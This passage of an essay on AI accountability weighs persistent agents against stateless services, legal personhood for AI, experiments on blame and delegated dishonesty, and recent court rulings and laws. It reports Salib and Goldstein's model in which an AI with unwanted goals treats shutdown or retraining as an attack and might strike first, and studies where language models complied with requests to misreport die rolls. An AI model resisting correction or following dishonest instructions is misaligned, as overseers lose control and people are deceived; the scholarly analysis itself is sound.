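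Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour could also emerge unintentionally. He says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he calls for more research on when such behaviour emerges. But he denies that a group of services automatically amounts to one agent. A client can get a second opinion from a competing service, which is impossible with a single agent. Services can also have opposed tasks, so that one proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. A service that cannot adapt its behaviour cannot negotiate a secret arrangement with the others.

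He adds that a large system can tend in a certain direction without wanting anything. The world economy tends to accumulate resources and improve technology, but it isn't a single agent with a will. In the same way, a collection of AI services might, without any plan to take control, show some of the tendencies Bostrom predicts for agents.

This is a reasonable reply to the fear that many services would turn into one scheming mind, but it helps much less with keeping humans responsible. The checking and payment systems in the invoice example had no common plan, and they still paid a thief because of a comment that no employee had read. Dividing the work also gave the firm more places to look for the cause, and perhaps two vendors who could blame each other. Competing services would help only if the firm arranged for one to challenge another, for instance by having a third system question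 every payment to a new account.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of the Scientist AI could act as a guardrail and block answers likely to cause harm. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and say that laws and international agreements must accompany technical measures. But a guardrail meant to protect against hidden memory would need some memory itself, because without a record of earlier steps it would miss a harm that built up gradually, as the forgetful secretary would. People could control what went into that record.

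Supporters of stateless parts have a better answer if they focus on where the memory is stored. Tickets, files and messages are outside the model, where a firm can read, filter and delete them. Drexler similarly argues that developers can control what information goes into a system and what it retains, even when nobody understands its inner workings. In the invoice case, the firm could have prevented the payment system from reading old tickets, or required a clerk to sign any ticket that mentioned bank details. But a firm can do the same with a standing agent that keeps its notes in readable files, so this answer supports controlling what a system can reuse more than it supports making each part forget.

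## The case for AI agents that persist and answer for their acts

If people can control what a system reuses, they have less reason to make it forget. Some researchers go further and argue that lasting agents would be easier to hold to account. People demand explanations from one another partly to punish, but also to find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. An agent can take part in this process only if it still exists when people question it, has a record of what it did, and applies any correction to its next task.

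### What giving an account involves

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what a software agent would need in order to give and demand accounts itself, rather than only being something that people investigate. Accountability has no settled definition. They cite a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. But they also find wide agreement that it is a relation between a party who owes an account and a party entitled to ask for one. They adopt three phases from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans:

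1. Information: the agent reports what it did and how things turned out.
2. Debate: the other party questions the report, and the agent adds detail and defends its choices.
3. Judgment: the other party decides whether the conduct was acceptable and what should follow.

Instead of sanctioning an agent, the party it answers to may order it to correct the error, require compensation, or change the rules so that the error does not recur. An agent that expects questions must also prepare by choosing a plan it can defend and deciding what to record.

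Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake, in which a human operator supervises drones and ground robots from several countries. A supply robot arrives hours late, and wounded people get worse. When the operator asks why it didn't take the direct route, the robot reports that a rescue robot was in the way, so it took a detour and met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator then asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot replies that its rules allowed a request only if the existing map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old.

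The operator lowers the limit to one hour for every robot and postpones maintenance so that the drones can map more often. A few days later, several drones fail for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator should have consulted a technician.

The questions in this example uncover a bad rule that nobody had noticed. The finance manager could likewise question the invoice agent about the forged payment and learn about the stored note.

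A supporter of stateless design can reply that the agent does not need its own memory for any of this, because the firm can give a fresh copy of the system the log and any corrections. This reply is largely right. Giving an account requires a lasting record, a lasting identifier linking it to the right agent, and corrections that stay in force, but people can maintain all three. An agent that maintains them itself saves people work, which matters more as the number of corrections grows.

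The example also leaves out the harsher form of accountability. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes a soft form, in which institutions have to answer questions, from a hard form, in which someone can also impose sanctions and require compensation. The earthquake robots answer questions and receive new rules, but they face no penalty. An AI agent could be accountable in the hard sense only if someone could penalise it.

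### Assigning obligations one at a time

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose giving some agents a legal status that makes penalties possible. They agree with Bryson that society decides whether to confer personhood, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if personhood is a choice, people should ask which rights and duties would be useful to give a particular AI system, without first settling whether it is conscious or rational.

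Leibo and colleagues think people can divide personhood the way communities often divide ownership, into separate rights, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. They take the idea from research on property by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager. A society could let an AI agent make contracts and penalise it for breaking them without giving it a vote or protecting its welfare. Leibo and colleagues call one such combination "sanctionability without suffrage".

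Under the proposal by Leibo and colleagues, an agent must be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. For this purpose, humans have bodies and names, companies have registered offices, and an AI agent might have an entry in a public register or a cryptographic key. The proposal therefore concerns agents that keep state and remember past dealings, rather than the models that power them or one-off exchanges that leave no lasting state.

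This answers the fear that any legal status for AI would lead to full human rights. It doesn't yet explain why people should assign duties to the agent rather than to its owner.

### An agent with no owner

Leibo and colleagues' main reason for making AI agents answer for their acts is that some agents may have no owner. Their example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent had sold its checking service to hundreds of firms and let it pay its server bills from the fees. The developer dies, nobody takes over, and the fees keep arriving. Five years later, criminals learn how to get forged invoices past it. Bryson would hold the developer responsible for letting it run, but nobody is left to question or sue.

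They expect such cases to become common, because owners can also hide behind shell companies or decentralised networks. An ownerless agent might even be useful. Businesses that trusted an AI to settle a certain kind of dispute might keep using it after its owner had gone. The agent could then become harmful if it or the world around it changed.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. Ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or impossible to identify, so courts allow claims against the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. In the same way, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software.

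Alexander and colleagues think this misreads the precedent. A claim against a ship gives the court power over the ship so that the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the ship, including people who are absent or unknown. It does not make the ship a person. In the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, nobody held the wine responsible for anything. They also argue that when a river has legal personhood, another of Leibo and colleagues' precedents, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river.

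A pragmatist can answer that the label doesn't matter as long as the court has something to seize. But then courts could seize an ownerless agent as property, so the example supports a power of seizure more than it supports making the agent answer for itself.

The law could also try to prevent ownerless agents by requiring each one to have a named owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues find this insufficient. They say owners may escape liability by arguing that they did not control or foresee what the agent did. Legislatures can solve that problem by making owners liable without fault, as many do for dangerous animals. Their stronger objection is that the rule fails when the owner dies or cannot be found.

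Companies that rent out servers could reduce this problem by regularly checking that each agent still has a living owner or an active company behind it, and shutting it down if not. An agent that someone deliberately hid would escape these checks, but it would probably stay off a register of AI persons too. Leibo and colleagues suggest enforcing registration by having compliant businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The same method could enforce a rule that every agent have an owner.

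### Giving an AI something to lose

A different argument for legal status starts from the danger of conflict between humans and AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that have goals humans do not want, can anticipate what others will do, and are powerful enough to threaten humans but not certain to defeat them. Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more likely by letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

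Their argument uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They treat humans as one player and AI as the other. Either can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter:

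| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other doesn't, it yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and receive 1,000 each, although they would each have received 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

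Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans still make the AI work for them but treat it less harshly, with payoffs of 1,500 to the AI for obeying and 3,500 to humans. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer using it to leaving it alone.

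This arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to keep obeying, and humans more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so no division would satisfy both. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep a promise to give up so much.

Contracts differ because trade makes both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's model of a single exchange, each side gains 3 if both keep their word. Without courts, a cheat would gain 5, so neither side would trust the other. With courts, a cheat gains only 2 after paying damages and legal costs. A successful attack brings 5,000 but ends all trade, whereas exchanges can be repeated. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than an attack would have brought.

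The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, since otherwise humans could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Courts could then punish an AI that broke the rules by taking away some of these rights, with fines or bans from certain business matched to the offence.

The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave out the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. Suppose that each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less to a player than the one before. Endless trade is then worth 3/*d* in total, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006. A player who discounted each exchange by 0.1% would gain more by attacking a peaceful partner, however long trade could last. With one exchange a day,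 the limit is a discount of about 20% a year, and a patient player could easily stay below that. Trade therefore prevents attacks only if it is frequent and valuable compared with what an attack could win.

Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, before AI becomes dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. It is unclear how far this evidence about humans applies to AI.

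They also acknowledge that an AI would have little reason to trade with humans if it could defeat them while losing almost nothing, or if it had no use for their work. Human work might remain useful even if AI became better at every task. For example, an AI short of computer chips could pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something it valued more. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it might prefer to take the energy and let people starve.

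This argument gives persistence a larger role than the others do. Repeated trade is valuable only to an agent that will be there for later exchanges, can keep its earnings and has a goal it can use them for. But a system with no interest in anything beyond its current task would have no reason to resist shutdown, as Drexler points out, so it would not face the dilemma. Salib and Goldstein explain how people might live with lasting agents whose goals conflict with their own, but that is not a reason to build such agents. They say it might be wise to forbid these systems until people can make them safe, though they see many political and practical barriers to a ban.

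Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also reduce human control. The penalties work because the AI has property and legal protection, and that protection would limit its owner's power to delete or retrain it. They would attach duties to the AI's rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. A firm that can withdraw its invoice agent's payment credential would gain nothing from giving the agent such rights and duties.

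### Empty accounts and fresh copies

A penalty can also fail because the agent has no money. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised this objection against electronic persons, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) applies it to self-driving cars. Chesterman also rejects the comparison between AI systems and companies, because a company's decisions ultimately trace back to humans, while an AI system's may be opaque even to its makers.

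Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law to address how an AI agent could pay for harm it causes. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, called a *peculium*, and creditors could claim from the owner only up to the fund's value. Similarly, an AI agent might need registered capital or insurance before it could operate. This would ensure some money for compensation, but the limit on liability would protect the owner at the expense of victims whose losses exceed it.

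Chesterman would also require financial security for harm caused by AI, as well as traceable code and strict oversight duties, but would keep humans and companies liable. The law could combine these ideas by drawing compensation first from the agent's fund and holding its owner liable for the rest. A developer would then gain little by shifting costs onto the agent. Agents do not need personhood to do business either. Chesterman points out that laws such as America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already recognise contracts made by software and treat its mistakes as the user's.

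Copying is a harder problem. A person who loses a licence cannot easily become someone else, but an owner could replace a penalised agent with a copy under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new business. They describe two ways to make escape more difficult:

- Each agent has a permanent identifier that nobody can transfer, along with a deposit that it loses if it breaks the rules. Companies that provide the underlying models check a register and refuse to serve agents under sanction.
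- An agent can operate only if a supervisor and an organisation vouch for it. If it causes harm, they face milder penalties too, and new agents from the same source receive closer scrutiny.

These schemes show why sanctions need a lasting agent, because a fine or a ban changes later behaviour only if it still applies to the agent in its next task. But the identifier, the record of penalties and the deposit would be enough to carry the sanction over, so an agent could start each task without any memory and still be subject to a ban.

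Resetting an agent's memory could hide a fault or correct it. The invoice agent's owner might wipe its records to obstruct an investigation into why it paid the thief, or the manager might delete the note about bank details after the investigation so that the agent no longer relies on it. The firm should therefore keep the record for investigators even when it removes the note from the agent's memory.

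Leibo and colleagues list several purposes of sanctions, including deterring others, satisfying people's wish for justice, and removing a faulty system or correcting its behaviour. Bryson's argument that penalties mean nothing to software applies mainly to deterrence. Removal and correction work whether or not the agent cares what happens to it, though developers already do both without calling either one punishment.

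It is also unclear which agent a court would be penalising. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that many copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker. If a thousand copies shared one account, fining one would affect them all, but banning one would leave 999 to continue its work. Supervisors, model providers and owners who put up deposits are much easier to count, and these schemes would probably work mainly by putting pressure on them.

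### Machines that make moral judgments

An earlier dispute was about whether people should build machines that make moral judgments at all. In a 2019 paper, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that nobody had given a good reason to do so. Formosa and Ryan set out these objections and reply to them in *Making Moral Machines*. They use "artificial moral agent" for a machine that weighs ethical considerations and acts on them without live human input. Bryson means something different by "moral agent".

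According to Formosa and Ryan, van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that machines only need to be safe. For example, a lift door that might crush someone needs a sensor but doesn't need a conscience. They also argue that working where it could hurt people isn't enough reason to give a machine a conscience, because almost every machine does, including a toaster.

Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster but think safety does not settle every case. A robot that avoids pushing people into a river may still fail to rescue someone who falls in. A triage robot may have to choose between two patients when it cannot help both. A care robot may have to respect a patient's refusal to take medicine, although taking it would be safer. Formosa and Ryan argue that when no human can decide in time, the machine should weigh the moral considerations itself. In other cases a human can still decide. They note that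 Corti, a system that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the operator.

Their reply is convincing for decisions that cannot wait, but it does not show that the machine should persist or answer for what it decides. A triage robot could assess each patient carefully and keep no memory of them afterwards, while the hospital answers for the result. The invoice agent has even less need to decide alone, because a doubtful payment can usually wait until morning for a person to review it.

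Formosa and Ryan consider three possibilities for how responsible a machine could be. If it were fully responsible, people could blame it and refuse to cooperate with it. If it were not responsible at all, its developer, owner or user would answer for it. If it were partly responsible, regulation could assign the rest, for instance by making everyone who uses a self-driving car pay into an insurance scheme. They admit that insurance would not satisfy people who want a particular person punished. They also compare owners and developers of machines to dog owners, and conclude that each can bear part of the responsibility without controlling the machine directly.

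### When the agent and a human both answer

An employee can be held responsible for a careless act without excusing the employer. If a delivery driver carelessly causes a crash, the victim can usually claim from the employer, and the employer can discipline the driver, who may also be personally liable. Arguments about accountable machines often assume instead that any responsibility given to the machine must be taken away from a human.

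Cranefield and Oren's earthquake scenario follows this pattern, since the robots answer to the operator and the operator answers to a supervisor. A firm could arrange the same for its invoice agent. The agent would explain the forged payment to the finance manager, who would correct it. The manager would explain to the directors why nobody had reviewed the agent's notes, and the firm would owe the real supplier the full amount.

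The risk is that everyone blames someone else. Business managers use a RACI chart to avoid this, listing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Cranefield and Oren write that several people may be responsible for doing the work, but only one is accountable, with the authority to say yes or no. Applied to AI, this would mean that an agent's explanations add to what a human owes and never reduce it. The supplier could claim the whole loss from the firm even if the agent had its own fund.

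Under such a rule, the agent could take part in the information and debate phases while a human or a company bore the penalties. That would give Cranefield and Oren most of what they want from accountable agents without making the agent a legal person. It would also leave room for Bryson's concession that sanctions might turn out to be the simplest way to control a very complicated machine. The case for making an agent answer alone would then depend on agents that have no owner or are powerful enough to resist one.

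The comparison with employment fails in one important respect. An employer can press a driver to lie about the crash but cannot rewrite the driver's memory. A firm can edit its agent's notes, instructions and goals before anyone questions the agent, whose account would then match the edits. The account is worth having only if someone outside the firm holds a copy of the log that the firm cannot change. This greater power over the agent is also a reason to judge the firm more strictly than an employer whose driver disobeyed.

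## Whether people escape blame when AI acts

Bryson's case against accountable machines rests partly on the prediction that if a machine seems to act for itself, the people who built and ran it will find it easier to avoid responsibility. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction using invented accidents and small sums of money, and courts and legislatures have started to deal with the problem.

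### Dividing blame between a human and a machine

People blame machines, though often less than they blame humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer had participants judge the same decision when a person, a company or a robot made it. They also varied whether the decision-maker knew about a possible harm and whether the harm happened. Participants blamed the company about as much as the person, and blamed the robot somewhat less in three of the four combinations. They blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it did not, although a bad outcome usually increases the blame that humans receive. The study compared decision-makers with one another, so it does not show whether a robot's owner escapes blame.

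Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the machine's autonomy directly. In their story, an AI system gets money by hacking into bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated how much blame the user and the AI deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100:

| Version | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
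|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money and specifies the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame on the user fell sharply once the AI chose the means, and fell no further when it also chose the goal. Some of that drop reflects a difference in what the user did wrong, because the user orders a crime in the first version but not in the second. People would probably also judge a manager more harshly for ordering an employee to steal than for asking the employee to raise money. The result therefore supports Bryson's prediction less strongly than it appears to.

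Another of their experiments reversed the roles, with an AI asking a human to make money and the human choosing to hack. Participants rated the human's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. They blamed the AI less than they had blamed a human who gave the same innocuous instruction to an AI, whose rating was about 50.

Carro and Lagnado also found that blame on the user depends on who else the scenario includes. When they added a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants blamed the user less, even though this user had also left the system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. Another version described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had only asked for money was 28 in this version, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. This comparison is weaker than a direct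 test because the groups were recruited for different experiments. Still, it suggests a problem with trying to keep humans responsible by building AI out of many small services, since describing more parts may make the person who started them look less to blame.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Each participant considered a two-member team that had done something wrong while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no evidence of which member was at fault. The team paired a human with either another human or an AI.

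In every study, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In the first study, for example, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues expected this because they thought people would see the AI as working within limits that others had set. Their second study supported that explanation, and a later one found no sign that beliefs about the AI's mind caused the difference. But the participants risked nothing by accepting blame, and a loan officer who might lose a job could react differently.

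The two groups of results are compatible if blame depends on how freely the machine seems to act. People hold the human responsible when the AI looks like a constrained assistant, and shift blame towards the AI when it appears to have chosen the harmful act itself. If so, Bryson's prediction is partly right, and her advice to make machines look less like persons has some support. Making a robot's workings visible, as in the pilot study she reported, might help, although that study didn't measure blame.

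None of these experiments varied whether the AI remembered earlier tasks or kept the same identity between them. An experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) comes closest. It compared descriptions of an imaginary assistant called Corion, one of which gave it inner goals, self-direction and the ability to start interactions, all of which resemble parts of persistent agency. But the researchers measured how much mind people saw in Corion, how threatened they felt and whether they favoured bans, not whom they would blame for a harm. A direct test could describe the same forged payment twice, made once by an agent with months of notes and once by a system that had just started afresh.

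Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for limiting an AI's discretion is stronger than the evidence for limiting its memory. The standing invoice agent and a stateless system told once to pay everything due both resemble the second version of the hacking story, because in each case the firm sets a goal and the AI picks the payments.

### Where the machine's share goes

A court cannot order software to pay, so any blame that people assign to an AI has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories about unintended harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained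 that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again.

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) at first assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's data and no separate blame to its maker, reasoning that the company was not directly involved in the deletion. Bryson worries about this kind of reasoning. Jurors who saw more agency or feeling in the AI systems they used themselves were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story, so the tendency to blame AI does not seem to depend on mistaking machines for people.

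Three jurors who began with the same division for the leaked manuscript show how differently people can reassign the AI's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B kept the proportions between the other parties the same, which raised each party's share a little. Juror C gave the victim and the user more blame than they had at the start, and the company less. If the law reduced damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss could claim $90,000 under juror A's division and $75,000 under juror C's.

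Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. By juror A's standard, some of the AI's share leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, or 73%. By juror B's standard, which allows for simple rescaling, this happened in 26 of 95, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against victims and users, while the higher one is closer to what victims and users would lose from the change. Real jurors also discuss a case and hear lawyers argue about it, which might reduce or increase the leakage.

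Ruling that a machine cannot be at fault does not ensure that the people behind it answer for what it did. The law can add a rule that assigns the machine's share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues point to employment cases, where courts add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. The same rule would assign an AI's whole share to the firm that deployed it.

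They propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, so the victim can still be paid if the user has no money. The rule does not help when the leaked blame falls on the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 cases. They also checked whether jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay, and found that few changed their findings in a way that triggered or avoided such rules.

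### Delegating dishonest work

People could also excuse themselves when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-rolling task in which participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six. Only the participant saw the roll, so anyone could cheat by reporting a higher number.

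In the first study, 597 people were randomly divided into four groups. One group reported ten rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reports to a machine in different ways:

- With explicit rules, participants specified which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- With training examples, they chose a set of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports for the machine to learn from.
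- With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with the goal dial. A second study of 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats, which is easier to avoid when they can turn a dial towards profit without telling the machine to lie.

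How people delegated mattered more than whether they delegated to a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, far fewer than with the goal dial. Many human agents refused requests to cheat fully, although complying would have earned them more. Three of the four language models tested complied with 98% of such requests, and the fourth with 79%. Warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. All four models are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

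This is good evidence that delegation can weaken a person's own restraint, but weak evidence against persistence. The machine only had to complete one set of ten reports, so the effect did not require lasting memory. The vague goal mattered, and a firm can give a vague goal to a system with or without such memory. A manager who tells an invoice agent to hold on to cash as long as possible may get late payments to small suppliers without ordering them. Written rules about which payments may wait would make the manager decide this openly, and the agent could still keep its memory.

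### The nearest human

Keeping a human responsible can be unjust. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

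Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident but chose to keep the reactor running. Yet early headlines attributed the accident to human error, meaning the operators' error.

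In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

In studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants accepted more responsibility for a shared mistake because their partner was a machine, though nothing in the story suggested that they had caused it. An employee who reacts the same way might accept blame that belongs to a vendor or to senior managers, even if the company isn't looking for a culprit.

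Any design that restores human responsibility by having a person approve each step risks blaming someone who had no real chance to catch the error. Suppose a firm replaces its standing agent with a stateless system and asks one clerk to approve a thousand payments an hour. If a forged invoice gets through, the record will show that the clerk approved it, although no one could have checked that many invoices properly. Bryson's position largely avoids this problem because she holds responsible the people who make, own and decide to use a system. But a firm that adopts only her conclusion that a human must answer for the system could assign that responsibility to its most junior employee.

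How easily people escape blame may depend on their power within an organisation. *Who is responsible* (2025), a paper on robot errors and social identity, quotes the philosopher Dina Babushkina's view that robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best" and do not free humans from blame. It then raises the possibility that robots free some humans more than others, depending on each person's rank. The experiments on blame mostly compare one human with one machine, so they cannot show whether a director escapes blame more easily than a clerk.

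### When a company blames its software

Few court cases involve a company blaming its AI. The best known is a small claim against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly indicated that customers could apply for the discount after the trip. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

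In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low's (2024) message to a mailing list for legal scholars, highlights the central passage of the decision. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

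The ruling shows that existing law can handle the simplest version of the excuse. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the chatbot only supplied information. The airline also seems to have made a general claim about its representatives, and it was the tribunal that compared the chatbot to a separate entity.

California has since barred this excuse by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), an announcement by the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the rule a "simple but powerful guardrail" that will still work as the technology develops.

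The rule still lets defendants offer evidence about causation, about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of others. In a case about the forged invoice, the vendor could not argue that its agent had acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted the note about bank details, or that the firm should have read it. The firm could reply that the vendor had built an agent that applied its notes too broadly. The responsibility gap that Matthias described could therefore come back as a dispute about foreseeability, and the two sides have more to dispute when the agent has been writing its own notes for months.

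### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so first, in 2022, with a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, land, weather and plants.

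Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, studied the debates behind these first laws and found that they were largely a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and that fear of companies escaping liability was not the main reason. The sponsor in Idaho warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman also points out that the laws leave corporations as legal persons, which conflicts with the Utah sponsor's statement that personhood means being human.

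Later proposals are more concerned with responsibility, and their progress has been mixed:

- Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in its code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.
- North Dakota considered a ban in 2023, but Liebman found that legislators removed it and passed only a general definition of "person".
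- Oklahoma's House approved a ban in 2026, and the bill then stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports.
- Ohio's House Bill 469, which was still in committee in March 2026, would prevent AI from owning property, running a company or bearing liability. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, notes that it would also make users liable.
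- Kentucky may consider a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing it.

These laws prevent a state from adopting anything like the European Parliament's 2017 idea of electronic persons, but most do not determine who should pay instead. Ohio's bill would make users liable, which is debatable. A user is often the person with the least money and the least knowledge of how the system works, so the rule could create the moral crumple zones that Elish describes.

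The bans also have critics who agree with their purpose. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software, which is the reason the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill gave for it. But Rost objects that none of the state laws and bills he examined has an expiry date or a way to reconsider the matter if the science of machine consciousness changes. He suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Little would be lost, because states can deny AI personhood today without deciding permanently about future systems. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal rights organisation, is also challenging Utah's law in court, arguing that legislators cannot dictate such conclusions to judges. The case was still pending in mid-2026.

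### European liability without proof of fault

The European Union has focused on who pays for damage. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products released from 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

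The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether a product was defective. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a learned fault merely because it was absent on the day of sale. This answers much of Matthias's worry as far as compensation is concerned.

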